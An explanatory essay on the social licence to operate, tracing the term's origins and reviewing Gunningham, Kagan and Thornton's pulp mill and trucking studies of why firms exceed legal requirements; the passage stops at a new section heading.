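# The social licence to operate: Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton's research and the social licence for AI

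## What is a social licence to operate, and where did the idea come from?

A social licence to operate is the acceptance a company needs from nearby communities and the wider public, beyond what the law requires. The phrase is a metaphor, since no office issues the licence and no document sets out its terms. A company may not discover that it has lost its licence until residents pack a public hearing or campaigners turn up at its head office. The term became popular in mining in the 2000s, and people now use it for many other industries, including artificial intelligence and the data centres it runs on.

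The best-known empirical work on the idea concerns pulp mills, which turn wood into the raw material for paper and have a long history of polluting rivers and air. In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (2002), Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton quote a mill manager who told them, "We have to continuously convince the public we have a right to exist." A mill with valid permits already has that right in law, so the manager evidently meant another kind of permission.

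Neil Gunningham trained in law and criminology before turning to social science. He is based at RegNet, the Australian National University's network (now a school) for research on regulation, though in 2002 he belonged to a different school of the university. His ANU profile page, *Emeritus Professor Neil Gunningham*, also lists a Fulbright scholarship at the University of California, Berkeley, where Robert Kagan was a political scientist and Dorothy Thornton worked at the law and society centre. The three produced four publications from their study of the same fourteen mills, starting with the 2002 discussion paper. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) reported the pollution data, and the book *Shades of Green* followed the same year. *Social license and environmental protection* (2004) was a journal version of the discussion paper.

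Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton changed their definition slightly between 2002 and 2004. In the 2002 version, the social licence depends on how far local communities, the wider society and various groups within it accept a corporation and its activities. In the 2004 abstract, it governs how far a corporation must meet society's expectations, "whether or not those expectations are embodied in law". The first definition describes people's opinion of a firm, while the second describes a constraint on it. Opinion doesn't always constrain a firm, since people may dislike a factory without being able to do anything about it. Both papers also refer to what societies "or influential elements within them" find unacceptable, so on their account a small, well-organised group can set the terms of a social licence whatever the majority thinks.

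### Who coined the term

Histories of the phrase usually begin with Jim Cooney, who was director of international and public affairs at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome. Thomson (2019), in *The social license to operate*, traces its use in mining to a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997, where Cooney argued that a mine needs both a legal licence from the government and an unwritten one from local communities, who can withhold it and expose the project to conflict and delay. Cooney gives the same date in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*. The phrase came up again two months later at a World Bank meeting in Quito. Others, including the philosopher Hugh Breakey, credit the first published use to W. Henson Moore, president of the American Forest and Paper Association, in 1996.

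Neither man coined the expression. For *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, Vanclay (2026) searched newspaper databases and academic indexes and found earlier uses by people he could not connect with either of them. Florence Hamrick, who received her doctorate in education in May 1996, wrote in her thesis that colleges have "something like a social license to operate". That June, John Colligan, a Shell executive, warned in a speech that a company could lose its social licence. In August, Don Argus, the head of National Australia Bank, said that Australian banks' social licence was tenuous. All three used the expression as if their audience already knew it. When Vanclay wrote to Moore in 2018, Moore replied that he had not invented it and could not recall where it came from.

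The phrase "licence to operate", without the word "social", is older. Between 1993 and 1995 the Royal Society of Arts in London ran an inquiry called *Tomorrow's Company*. Its final report used the phrase fourteen times to mean public confidence in the legitimacy of a business, and criticised old-fashioned companies for assuming that the law adequately describes what the public will accept. Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, told Vanclay that he had probably heard the idea in 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director at BP, who said it was often used in the extractive industries. This is weak evidence, because Goyder was recalling a conversation from more than thirty years earlier and Malpas has died. The printed uses are stronger evidence, and they are enough to rule out the Cooney story as an account of who invented the phrase, though Vanclay does not know who did.

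### What mining did with it

Mining has a better claim to having put the phrase to practical use. Most industries can choose sites where they expect to be welcome, but a mining company has to go where the ore is, and people usually live there already. Susan Joyce and Ian Thomson, two consultants working in Canada, set out the consequences in a 1999 paper, which the Canadian Institute of Mining, Metallurgy and Petroleum published in 2000 as *Earning a social licence to operate*.

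Joyce and Thomson began by observing that communities across Latin America had challenged mining projects more often over the previous decade, even as governments there brought in modern mining codes and environmental laws much like those of developed countries. The new laws had reassured companies, which could cost and manage risks that the law defined. Joyce and Thomson called the danger from community challenges "social risk" and presented the social licence as the main tool for managing it. They thought local people wanted some control over their own future and a part in the project from its earliest stages, and did not think most challengers opposed mining as such.

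In a companion paper, *Future Social and Economic Realities for Mineral Exploration*, Thomson and Joyce explain why a permit from the national government was not enough for a company to operate. In a country like Canada, they argue, the state mediates between company and community through settled laws and courts that people can use. In much of the Latin American countryside, the government had little presence, people might not trust it, and few knew the new laws, so a permit could look like a pact between officials and foreigners. One company explored in Ecuador for five years, and its only contact with the neighbours was hiring labourers. When it announced a joint venture in the international press, local people learned the size of the planned mine from the coverage. They demanded full information and a place in the discussions, got no answer, and joined an international campaign that drove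 the company off the property.

In the central Andes, a small Canadian firm promised local groups that it would stop work until they reached an agreement. Just before the public meeting, it issued a press release for investors in Canada, saying it would resume drilling as soon as possible. A Catholic order sent the text to South America, a local radio station broadcast it, and the meeting ended in a riot that kept the company away for eighteen months. Thomson and Joyce were advising mining companies and chose cases that suited their advice, so we can learn from their stories how a firm can lose acceptance, but little about how often it happens.

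According to Vanclay, Gunningham and his colleagues picked up the term from people in the pulp and paper industry during fieldwork in 1999. The mills may have got it from their own industry rather than from mining. Moore ran the American paper industry's association, and in late 1997 the new chief executive of MacMillan Bloedel, a forestry company active in British Columbia, ordered a review of its logging to improve what he called its social licence. His staff could not find a definition, so they wrote their own: "meeting social expectations beyond the law".

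### Why would a firm do more than the law asks?

Behaviour of that kind was hard to explain with deterrence theory, the standard theory of regulation. In that theory, the firm is what Kagan had earlier called an "amoral calculator". It complies only if *pF* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the cost of complying, *F* is the penalty for a violation and *p* is the probability that the firm will have to pay it. If a water treatment system costs $1 million and regulators catch and fine one offender in ten, the firm will build the system only if the fine is more than $10 million. Kagan and colleagues write that, if this theory is right, a firm's conduct should depend on the strictness of the rules, the likelihood of detection and the severity of the sanctions. The cleanest mills should then be found where regulators are toughest.

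The American and Canadian mills for which the researchers had figures released, on average, well under half the amounts of the two main water pollutants that their permits allowed. A firm that weighed only its spending against the expected penalty would have no reason to go past the legal minimum, because once its discharges are safely inside the permit, the expected penalty is zero and further spending is money lost.

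Part of that gap has ordinary explanations. Some equipment saves more in wasted material than it costs. Some over-compliance is a margin of safety, since a mill that normally stays far below its permit limits can have a bad day without breaking the law. Gunningham and colleagues compare this to driving five miles an hour below the limit on a well-policed road. Deterrence theory can explain that margin, and it can also explain why firms install equipment early when they expect the rules to tighten. It explains the rest poorly. Gunningham and colleagues call these remaining steps "good citizenship" measures, which neither existing or pending rules nor an ordinary estimate of return would justify. Managers defended the spending by pointing to the firm's reputation.

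A defender of the theory could reply that neighbours and newspapers also punish firms, and that a firm responding to them is still calculating. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton would grant much of this. One corporate official told them that, from a business standpoint, "it's risk management". But the defender would be giving up the claim that had guided policy, that legal penalties are what drive firms' behaviour. The defender would also still have to explain who punishes firms, for what, and how a manager can know in advance.

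### Three licences

To deal with those questions the authors described a company as holding a "licence to operate" with three strands.

The legal licence, which Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton also call the regulatory licence, consists of the laws, permits and regulatory demands that a company must meet. For a pulp mill, this includes numerical limits on what it may put into a river. In 1991, British Columbia added a rule requiring mills to eliminate chlorinated organic compounds, a by-product of bleaching with chlorine, from their discharges by the end of 2002.

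The economic licence consists of the demands of investors, lenders and customers, above all for an adequate return. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton admit that the term only relabels familiar market pressures, to make the parallel with the other two licences clear. Those pressures can still be severe. One Canadian firm invested early and heavily in chlorine-free pulp, expecting buyers to pay extra for it. They did not, the mill lost money, and the company replaced its managing director.

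The social licence consists of what neighbours, campaign groups and the public will accept. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton call the people who set and enforce these terms "social licensers". The permit for a mill in Georgia did not mention the colour of the water the mill released, so management could have fought local complaints about the colour. It chose instead to spend money on the problem, reasoning that "it's the local stakeholders that give us the right to operate".

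Unlike the legal and economic licences, the social licence has no formal means of enforcement. A regulator can fine a mill and a bank can refuse it a loan, but residents and campaigners have to act through the other two licences, for example by persuading customers to boycott the mill or pressing officials to prosecute. Managers often acted on a complaint well before it led to legal or commercial trouble, which Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton treat as evidence that the social licence is more than a name for the early stages of such trouble. However, a prudent manager concerned only with avoiding that trouble would also act early.

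### Licence or driver?

Scholars of business and the environment had mostly written about the "drivers" of corporate behaviour, such as regulation and market forces. Gunningham and colleagues came to think the word was "somewhat impoverished". A driver acts on a firm from outside, in one direction and independently of other forces, and its meaning is clear. At the mills, they saw something more like the terms of a permit that both sides kept reinterpreting.

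Smell is the most common complaint about pulp mills. An affluent suburb may find it intolerable, while a town with few other employers may call it "the smell of money", so a manager has to work out the local terms of the social licence and can get them wrong. Companies can also reshape the terms. One mill used to design new installations in private and announce them once the board had approved the cost. It later began briefing a community committee at the preliminary stage. The committee wanted no increase in effluent, and because the engineers knew this early, they could design for low water use and make offsetting savings elsewhere in the plant. The community raised no objections.

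The strands also strengthen each other. New Zealand's Resource Management Act made the social licence stricter by giving individuals the right to make submissions on a mill's permit and to challenge changes to it. One mill received 169 submissions in 1994–95, and 32 people spoke at the public hearings. Managers who might once have ignored the neighbours now faced years of delay if they did. Community support can also help a company deal with regulators. An American mill in a dispute with regulators over the clean-up of a contaminated site won the support of local environmental groups, and its environmental manager said that this support brought about a settlement that saved millions of dollars.

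This is closer to how managers described their situation, but it is harder to measure. Researchers can try to measure separate drivers one at a time, whereas the terms of the licences keep changing and the licences work through one another. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton acknowledge that they could not put a meaningful number on the social pressure each mill faced. Later critics have emphasised the concept's vagueness.

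### The regulatory theory behind it

The three-licence scheme belongs to a broader shift in the study of regulation, much of it at the Australian National University, away from treating regulation as a matter between government and firm alone. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed that regulators begin with persuasion, move up a pyramid of sanctions, through warnings and fines towards closure, only when a firm fails to cooperate, and come back down when it does. They also wanted citizens' groups involved, since a regulator that deals only with industry may end up serving it. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, still treats that third party as indispensable. Gunningham and Peter Grabosky extended the idea in their book *Smart Regulation* (1998). Gunningham and Sinclair (2017), in a chapter also called *Smart regulation*, describe a pyramid with three faces: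 government can escalate up one, industry bodies up the second, and third parties such as campaign groups, customers and insurers up the third. Their example of the third face is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from well-managed forests and relies on consumers to give the certificate value, with boycotts as the final sanction. Both theories are advice to governments about how to arrange such pressure. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton's work on social licence began with managers who already felt the pressure, whether or not any government had arranged it. They drew similar practical advice from what they heard: a government that wants cleaner mills should publish each mill's emissions and give people living nearby a legal right to object.

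## What did the pulp mill study find?

Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton wanted to know why some pulp mills polluted much less than others that made the same product in much the same way. They looked for mills that made bleached pulp with the same technology, so that differences in equipment would not obscure other causes. Fifteen agreed to take part and one closed, which left four mills in British Columbia, four in Washington State, three in Georgia, two in New Zealand and one in Australia. In 1998 and 1999 the researchers held about 70 interviews. They spoke to environmental managers at every mill, usually to the mill manager too, and to regulators at ten of the mills and activists at six. They promised confidentiality, so their publications use two-letter labels for the mills, such as TS and JF.

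Kagan and colleagues chose three mills for an excellent reputation, two for a reputation that was average or worse, and one because its owner ran two other mills in the sample. They chose the other eight for their location alone. The sample is good for comparing clean mills with dirty ones, but because it wasn't random, we can't use it to estimate how common either kind is. It also contains no firm that habitually evaded the law. The researchers remark that such firms tend to turn social scientists away.

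The researchers collected three measures of water pollution. Biological oxygen demand (BOD) measures the organic waste in the water, which uses up oxygen as it decays. Total suspended solids (TSS) are particles carried in the water, such as wood fibre. Absorbable organic halides (AOX) serve as a proxy for dioxins and similar chlorinated compounds, which come from bleaching and build up in the food chain. The researchers obtained BOD and TSS figures for twelve mills and AOX figures for nine. They left air pollution, including the smell that neighbours complained about most, out of the statistics because they lacked comparable measures.

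### What regulation explains

None of the mills was a serious offender. At the nine American and Canadian mills where the researchers could compare discharges with permits, BOD averaged 38% of the permitted amount and TSS averaged 36%. Individual mills ranged from 18% to 85% for BOD. Among the twelve mills with BOD figures, the three cleanest released less than a quarter as much per day as the three dirtiest, and differences in production did not account for the gap.

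Jurisdiction explained little of the variation in the mills' performance. American mills were as likely to be in the bottom half of the sample as in the top half. Under deterrence theory they should have been the cleanest, since American regulators had a reputation for detailed rules and heavy penalties. Officials at one company with mills in both countries complained of an "enforcement frenzy" in the United States and praised Canada's cooperative approach. Average BOD and AOX did not differ significantly between jurisdictions, and for TSS the only significant difference was between British Columbia and New Zealand. With so few mills in each place, a statistical test could detect only large differences, so these results don't show that the regulators were all equally effective. But mills under the same government could perform very differently. In Washington, BOD ranged from 1,271 to an estimated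 4,726 kilograms a day.

Regulation still mattered. The largest cuts in pollution came from two expensive changes. Mills built secondary treatment plants, in which bacteria digest the waste before the water leaves the site, and they replaced chlorine gas with chlorine dioxide for bleaching. Firms made many of these investments because a rule required them or because they expected one soon. Companies could also be confident that a rule would make their competitors spend the money too.

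The timing of the rules helps to explain why some Canadian mills looked so good. American mills had to install secondary treatment in the 1970s, while mills on the British Columbian coast did not have to until the 1990s. By 1998 the British Columbian mills had newer treatment plants and, on average, lower BOD and TSS. A comparison of jurisdictions in a single year therefore partly measures the age of the equipment. In *Shades of Green* the three researchers also treat steadily tightening standards as crucial to the improvement across the industry, and they use social pressure, economics and management to explain the differences that remained.

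Parent companies' past earnings accounted for some of those differences. Mills whose parents had earned more in the early 1990s tended to have lower discharges at the end of the decade, whereas the parents' current size and profits had no detectable effect. A delay between earnings and lower discharges is plausible because a treatment plant takes years to plan, finance and build.

### Two mills in Washington

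The best evidence for social pressure is a comparison of two mills in Washington, TS and JF, which had the same state and federal regulators. TS released 1,271 kilograms of BOD a day and JF an estimated 4,726. JF belonged to the larger corporation, which had a better profit margin than most in the sample, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain JF's higher discharge.

The TS mill stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city that no longer depended on timber. Office workers and commuters could see it, and several environmental groups watched it closely. Its environmental manager met most of these groups two or three times a month, and the company invited activists to its permit negotiations. When a pipe burst and sent foaming effluent into the bay, the company closed the mill, put a floating barrier around the foam, and phoned the regulators and the community.

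JF was the main employer in a small company town, miles from the nearest large city. Owners of expensive riverside holiday homes disliked its plumes, and after a chlorine leak forced some neighbours to evacuate, JF had to install chlorine monitors. But environmental groups did not make regular inquiries, and JF's managers mentioned no voluntary measures to win anyone's trust. Kagan and colleagues conclude that JF's less demanding social licence was probably "a very important reason" for the difference between the mills.

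The comparison has several problems. JF used two production processes, one of them far more polluting than the technology at the other mills. The researchers corrected for this by estimating what JF would have released if it had made all its pulp by the cleaner process. The figure of 4,726 is therefore an estimate, and the size of the gap depends on its accuracy. They also corrected JF's TSS figure, but they mention no correction for AOX, on which JF was by far the worst mill. TS was the second worst of the nine on AOX, although Kagan and colleagues write that it did "reasonably well".

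The legal licences were not identical either. When the state ordered both mills to control dioxin, it gave TS 18 months to submit an engineering report. JF had to submit a preliminary report within six months, a detailed plan within eight and the engineering report within ten, and needed the agency's approval for the plan and the engineering report. The agency presumably watched JF more closely because it trusted JF less. JF was still the dirtier mill, so it is hard to blame the gap on lax regulation.

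TS was in a demanding city, but that alone did not make the mill open with its neighbours. The mill's previous owner was notorious for neglecting the local environment, and it began to welcome activists only after its management changed.

### Management style

Kagan and colleagues suspected that managers' attitudes determined how a mill responded to pressure. They ranked each mill's "environmental management style", meaning how committed its managers were to environmental goals, judging by what the managers said and did. They considered how actively managers looked for improvements, how they responded to regulators, customers, neighbours and activists, and how well they had built environmental care into daily routines. None of the mills in the sample fell into the lowest of the five types.

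| Management style | Typical attitude | Mills with BOD figures | Average BOD (kg a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Believer | Gives reasons of principle as well as business reasons | 3 | 1,288 |
| Environmental Strategist | Sees a good environmental record as long-term business sense | 4 | 2,304 |
| Committed Complier | Takes the rules seriously but seldom looks beyond them | 4 | 3,607 |
| Reluctant Complier | Aims for the legal minimum and tolerates short cuts | 1 | 4,726 |
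| Environmental Laggard | Complies only to avoid enforcement | 0 | – |

The ranking correlated with BOD discharges at 0.76, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the other two pollutants, Kagan and colleagues give correlations of 0.66 for TSS and 0.57 for AOX in the main text, but 0.55 for TSS and 0.66 for AOX in a note. All of these correlations are positive, but the BOD result is safer to rely on.

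Among the seven American mills, those with more environmentally committed managers reported fewer chemical spills. In 1998 and 1999, the True Believers reported none, while the Environmental Strategists averaged 1.5 a year and the Committed Compliers 3.5. Training and maintenance can prevent spills without a large new investment, so this fits the researchers' view that day-to-day care made a difference as well as better equipment.

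The ranking is open to some doubt. The three researchers sensibly agreed on each mill's style before they analysed the pollution data, but the lowest category, Reluctant Complier, contains only one mill, JF, and its figure is an estimate. Higher profits in the early 1990s were also associated with a more ambitious style later, and a rich company may find it easier to be a True Believer. The researchers also gave mills credit for responding to neighbours and activists, so a good score may partly reflect the social pressure that they wanted to distinguish from management.

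This overlap affects the comparison in Washington, because TS was a True Believer and JF was the Reluctant Complier. Kagan and colleagues describe another pair, PW and IG, that avoids this problem, though they do not present it that way. Both mills were Committed Compliers under financial strain. PW was visible from a busy highway and had faced dramatic protests, while IG was far from any major population centre and had not. PW released 1,000 kilograms of BOD a day and IG released 4,663. But PW was on the coast of British Columbia and IG was in Georgia, so PW had one of the newer treatment plants that Canadian law had recently required. Neither pair holds both management style and government constant.

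Researchers would normally use multivariate regression to estimate the effect of each influence while holding the others constant. Kagan and colleagues had only fourteen mills, too few for regression, and no measure of social pressure to include. They therefore relied largely on interviews and paired cases to judge that social pressure and management were the most powerful influences on how far mills went beyond compliance.

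Companies could also resist pressure outright. When Greenpeace campaigned against AT, a mill in New Zealand, the company sought court injunctions against individual campaigners and tried to reach local schools before Greenpeace did. Its environmental manager recalled that "our PR guy enjoyed the scrap". AT had the highest BOD and TSS discharges in the sample.

### How pressure reached the mills

The interviews are better evidence of how social pressure worked than of how much it achieved. In the discussion paper that became their 2004 article, Gunningham and colleagues say that people outside the mill could use this pressure to get existing law enforced, get the law tightened, or persuade the company to spend more than the law required.

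Neighbours could use existing law against a mill by complaining about its smell. Regulators seldom treat odour as a priority, because they think it does little harm to health or wildlife. But the environmental manager of an Australian mill said that his company had been to court three or four times, always over odour, and had pleaded guilty each time. On one still night a fault sent foul-smelling waste down the drain. The nearest house was two kilometres away and the nearest towns five or six, yet the regulator received many complaints and prosecuted. Gunningham and colleagues inferred that the regulator prosecuted breaches only when enough people complained, which would mean that neighbours in effect decided when the law was enforced.

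The campaign against dioxin in British Columbia changed the law. In November 1988, scientists found dioxins in shellfish near one of the mills. Greenpeace and others held dramatic protests, and in 1989 the province announced tighter limits on BOD and TSS and higher fines. The campaign also led to the province's 1991 rule against chlorinated compounds, which set a target of zero AOX. Greenpeace then organised a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany, which led some customers of Canadian mills to ask for chlorine-free pulp. Across the province, AOX discharges fell from 0.6–6 kilograms per tonne in 1991 to 0.2–0.72 in 1998.

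This was a much larger fall than in the United States, where mills faced no such rule. American mills also exported less to Europe, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the fall was due to the rule and how much to customers. One American mill's experience suggests that pressure from customers could be enough to reduce discharges. RF, in Georgia, made pulp for nappies and decided in 1989 to reduce AOX because European buyers were worried about dioxin. By 1998 it had the lowest AOX discharges in the sample.

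The zero target never took effect. *Pulp pollution*, by the Georgia Strait Alliance, a campaign group, says that the mills met an interim target and that the government repealed the final one in 2002, as the deadline approached. *The facts behind the "Zero AOX" goals in pulp and paper mills* (Christie, 2003), by a process engineer, replied to such critics that the goal had never been achievable. As of August 2026, British Columbia's *Pulp Mill and Pulp and Paper Mill Liquid Effluent Control Regulation* (1990) allows mills that use the standard chemical process up to 0.6 kilograms of AOX per tonne, unless their permits set a lower limit. Most mills were probably near or below that level by 1998. The campaign won a large reduction, and the weaker rule protected most of it, but campaigners could not hold the government to its promise once the public was paying less attention.

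Voluntary spending is the most direct evidence for a social licence, since the law can't explain it. AK, a mill in British Columbia, spent $13 million on an odour control system that no regulation required. Its managers said they did this "to pacify the community". They also said that the mill used to receive 300 to 350 complaints a year and had received about 50 so far in the year of the interview, so the full-year fall was somewhat smaller than these figures suggest.

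In other cases it is harder to tell voluntary action from preparation for new rules. Greenpeace activists once climbed the head office of the company that owned PG, a mill in Georgia, and hung a banner. Staff there called the protest "the start of a wake-up". The company hired a former regulator as a senior vice-president and adopted new environmental goals, and PG's BOD fell from about 15,000 pounds a day in late 1990 to about 5,000 in 1996. But the mill received a new permit in November 1995, and Gunningham and colleagues accept that the mill made some of the later cuts because it expected stricter limits.

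Managers often explained such spending in terms of reputation capital, the goodwill a company builds with communities and regulators and can draw on when something goes wrong. One said, "You have to develop the relationship in times of peace". Every other pulp company in one American state appealed the dioxin limits in their new permits, but one company that disliked its limit did not, because it feared looking as if it had something to hide. Another firm had so much local goodwill that residents reacted with hostility when Greenpeace considered a campaign against it, and Greenpeace chose easier targets. The manager of a less popular mill said its account with the public was empty or overdrawn. Local opposition to its planned waste dump meant it might have to ship the waste away by barge at much greater cost.

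### Laws that gave communities more power

Neighbours had more influence where the law gave them a formal role. The strongest example in the interviews is New Zealand's Resource Management Act, which gave them the right to contest a mill's permit. Almost everyone the researchers interviewed there emphasised the Act's enormous impact, and mills said they had become much more responsive to local concerns. An Australian law had a similar effect by requiring firms to draw up environmental improvement plans and consult local people about them.

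The pollution figures do not clearly support this. One New Zealand mill, IK, had fairly low BOD, but IK and AT had the two highest TSS figures in the sample, and AT also had the highest BOD. Perhaps the hearings of the mid-1990s had not yet led to new equipment, or perhaps residents used their rights to press for other things, such as less smell. On this evidence, the right to object made managers pay attention, but we can't conclude that it reduced water pollution.

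New Zealand's Parliament replaced the Act in September 2026. According to the New Zealand Government's *RMA era ends as new system passes Parliament* (2026), regional plans and national standards will settle more questions in advance, and about 45% of permit applications could disappear. The government says this will free people from seeking permission for low-impact activities, so a pulp mill would probably still need a permit. But a regional plan may already have decided some of what the mill's neighbours want to contest.

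Publicity could also strengthen the neighbours' position. British Columbia published a scorecard of mills' environmental performance and their major breaches of the rules. Managers tried to avoid scoring badly, and one explained that "public pressure is more demanding than the regulatory agencies". Foulon, Lanoie and Laplante (1999) tested this claim statistically, which is rare in this subject. Their paper, *Incentives for Pollution Control*, covers 15 of the province's pulp and paper mills from 1987 to 1996. From 1990 the environment ministry published a list of polluters, usually twice a year, which is probably the scorecard the managers had in mind.

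Foulon and his co-authors used regression to separate the effect of the list from those of fines, prosecutions and the stricter standards of 1990. The new standards had the largest effect, cutting BOD by roughly 3,800 to 4,500 kilograms a day at each mill. Being listed for breaking a permit cut it by about another 1,100. Fines had less effect than the list, but only 17 of 126 prosecutions led to a fine, and the fines totalled just $582,400. A province that fined mills heavily might have got a different result.

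Until 1994 the list had a second part, for operations that worried the ministry, some of which were obeying their permits. This part comes close to a direct test of the social licence, because it exposed companies to public disapproval without accusing them of breaking the law. Foulon and colleagues conclude that it had no effect on pollution, although their estimates show some improvement in mills' compliance with their TSS limits. Publicity worked much better against mills that had broken the law.

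## When does community pressure fail, and what do critics say?

Even in the pulp industry, which campaigners watched closely, a company could sometimes ignore its neighbours without consequences. One Canadian mill left unsightly effluent drying on the riverbanks downstream, and a local group strongly criticised the mill. The company said the environmental harm was slight, and the regulators agreed. According to Gunningham and colleagues, the managers were confident that the group had neither the political influence nor the independent scientific evidence to hurt the firm's finances or reputation.

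### What community pressure depends on

Gunningham and colleagues set out several conditions for a social licence to bind a company, and pressure weakens when any of them is missing. People must be able to notice a harm and trace it to a particular firm. They must be organised enough to agree on a demand and argue for it. Officials must treat the demand as important and legitimate, and the company must have a reputation or a market to lose.

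Unlike a bad smell, traces of dioxin in a river can be detected only by a laboratory. Even then, Gunningham and colleagues argue that the discovery of dioxin near pulp mills set off a campaign only because the public had already heard that it was toxic, and that the finding would otherwise have gone largely unnoticed in an obscure journal.

Poor or divided communities may struggle to agree on what they want, and officials can dismiss a badly argued demand as extremist. The social licence could therefore constrain a factory least where it does the most harm. Officials may also side with the company. In an earlier study of an asbestos mine, Gunningham found that regulators warned the company before inspections and ignored complaints from workers and residents, even though dust levels were far above the legal limit.

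Boycotts work best when the company has a well-known brand and when the harm is in the product itself. Dioxin turned up in nappies, coffee filters and tampons, which gave shoppers a personal reason to care how mills bleached their pulp. Most industrial pollution stays near the factory, where customers never come across it.

Managers can underestimate their critics. Louisiana-Pacific's mill at Samoa, California, which was not in the pulp study, failed to resolve complaints from the Surfrider Foundation, an environmental group, about the mill's ocean discharges. The group sued in 1989, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency joined the case. In a 1991 settlement, the company agreed to install the first totally chlorine-free bleaching system in the United States. But this mill had repeatedly broken its discharge limits, so the campaigners had a law to enforce, unlike the group on the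 Canadian riverbank.

### When customers won't pay

A company may also be willing to satisfy its critics but unable to afford it. Managers at other mills came to see the Canadian firm that lost money on chlorine-free pulp as an example of what not to do. Its new managing director went back to short-term financial targets, although the mill remained among the leaders on most measures of effluent control.

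Gunningham and colleagues take a more expensive example from a book by Forest Reinhardt. In the late 1980s, when pulp prices were high, the American paper company Champion began a $1 billion programme of environmental spending, partly to avoid conflict with people living downstream of its mills. It spent $330 million of this on its mill in Canton, North Carolina. The mill's discharges of chlorinated compounds fell to 0.1 kilograms per ton, far below what the EPA eventually required. By then pulp prices had fallen, and the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors. In 1999 Champion sold the mill to its employees, its managers and a New York investment fund.

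The fall in prices might have hurt Canton anyway, so we can't blame the refit for all of its trouble. But pulp is a commodity, and buyers cared more about its cost, brightness and strength than about how cleanly a mill had made it. Mills that moved early to cleaner bleaching gained little even when customers wanted it, because competitors soon did the same. So most mills took the law as their main guide.

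### The trucking study

If reputation and money matter this much, small companies the public has never heard of should feel little social pressure. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) looked for such companies in the American trucking industry.

Diesel trucks emit fine particles, which damage the lungs and heart, and nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone. California's air regulator estimated that diesel vehicles caused 4,500 extra deaths a year in the state. Federal law set increasingly strict limits for the makers of new engines, but it did not require truck owners to replace or clean up old ones. Many small firms could not afford a new truck, which could cost $150,000, or pollution controls for an old one, which cost between $10,000 and $25,000.

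The researchers sorted firms in California and Texas by size and by a rough indicator of environmental performance, then telephoned firms at random within each group until they had eight small and medium-sized firms in each state, with fleets of 4 to 363 trucks. In 2006 they interviewed company officials in their offices, usually for about an hour, about the age of the trucks, fuel, maintenance, speed, mileage and idling time. They put the answers into California's emissions model to estimate what a typical truck in each fleet would emit over 100,000 miles. The estimates depend on what firms reported, since nobody measured the exhaust. Estimated emissions varied more than twenty-fold, and for particles Thornton and colleagues put the gap between the best and worst firms at seventy-fold.

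None of the 16 firms had ever been the target of a campaign about its pollution. Complaints were usually about noise or stones that broke windscreens. Only two of the officials mentioned respiratory illness as an effect of trucking, and only one mentioned cancer. One official could think of no effects except spilled oil or diesel and the rubber from burst tyres.

The firms' market niche did influence their decisions. This niche consisted of the goods they carried, how far they carried them and what their customers wanted. A breakdown far from home is expensive, so firms that made more long trips had more trucks with engines from 2003 or later (a correlation of 0.7). Firms limited their trucks' speed mainly to save fuel, and they all bought the cheapest diesel they legally could. The state where a firm was registered made relatively little difference, though California's cleaner fuel and stricter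 maintenance rules had some effect.

Thornton and colleagues conclude that economic considerations, not social pressure, explained the firms' environmental performance. Their data support this better for particular decisions, such as buying a truck, than for total emissions. Long-haul drivers often sleep in the cab with the engine running, so a modern fleet can still pollute heavily. The firm that ranked last had no engine older than 2003. Firms in niches that encouraged newer trucks and better maintenance did not consistently perform better overall. Economic considerations were not the only motive for one Californian owner, who bought natural gas trucks partly because of his environmental beliefs, although a consortium paid half the cost of his fuelling station.

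The study also does not show that small trucking firms would resist social pressure, because the researchers deliberately chose firms outside the public eye, which had hardly felt any. Better-known companies behaved differently. UPS, for example, had bought 50 hybrid delivery trucks although no rule required it. Thornton and colleagues accept that small firms might also change if campaigners picketed truck depots or put up billboards linking diesel to childhood asthma.

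The closest thing to such a campaign took place at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where hundreds of old trucks sat idling. Protesters mostly targeted the ports, which wanted to expand but could not easily do so against organised opposition. Serious pressure began in the late 1980s, but the ports did not draft rules on truck emissions until 2006, and their ban on trucks from 1989 or earlier took effect only in October 2008. The campaign eventually reached small trucking firms through the ports, which were large organisations that could refuse them entry.

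### Why small firms need direct regulation

Thornton and colleagues argue that industries like trucking are unlikely to improve much without strong direct regulation. One trucker had worked out that a $6,000 auxiliary power unit would pay for itself in saved fuel within 18 months, but he couldn't afford one. A rule that applies to every firm makes it easier for them all to recover the cost by raising prices.

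But governments are reluctant to impose such rules when thousands of firms might go bankrupt. Subsidies would prevent the bankruptcies, but at great public expense. In their slides for an EPA workshop, *The Persistence of Economic Factors in Shaping Regulation and Environmental Performance*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2008) calculated that Texas had spent $57 million to replace 1,300 old trucks, and that replacing another 38,000 would cost about $1.7 billion. California finally adopted a rule for private fleets in December 2008. Outside the ports, small operators did not have to buy or retrofit anything until 2013, and some older trucks could stay on the road until 2020.

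Regulation can also create some of the missing social pressure. It gives neighbours and journalists an official standard for judging a firm, and publicity around a new rule can alert people to a harm they had not noticed. Thornton and colleagues point to electroplating, another industry of small, obscure firms with thin profit margins, where years of inspection and enforcement seem to have made compliance normal. If they are right, community pressure is a poor substitute for law in industries where enforcement is weakest.

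Research on other small firms is mostly consistent with this. *The Social Licence as a Form of Regulation* (Lynch-Wood and Williamson, 2007) develops a model to explain why social pressure rarely takes firms with fewer than 250 employees beyond compliance. Such firms made up 99% of all companies in the European Union, so any policy that relies on social licence has a large gap. For *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, Lynch-Wood and Williamson (2015) interviewed the owners and managers of 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers. They again found that social pressure was generally weak and that regulation remained essential. But some firms did respond to pressure, usually from people with a specific interest of their own to protect, and these firms usually made cheap, simple changes that dealt with the complaint.

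### A test on individual managers

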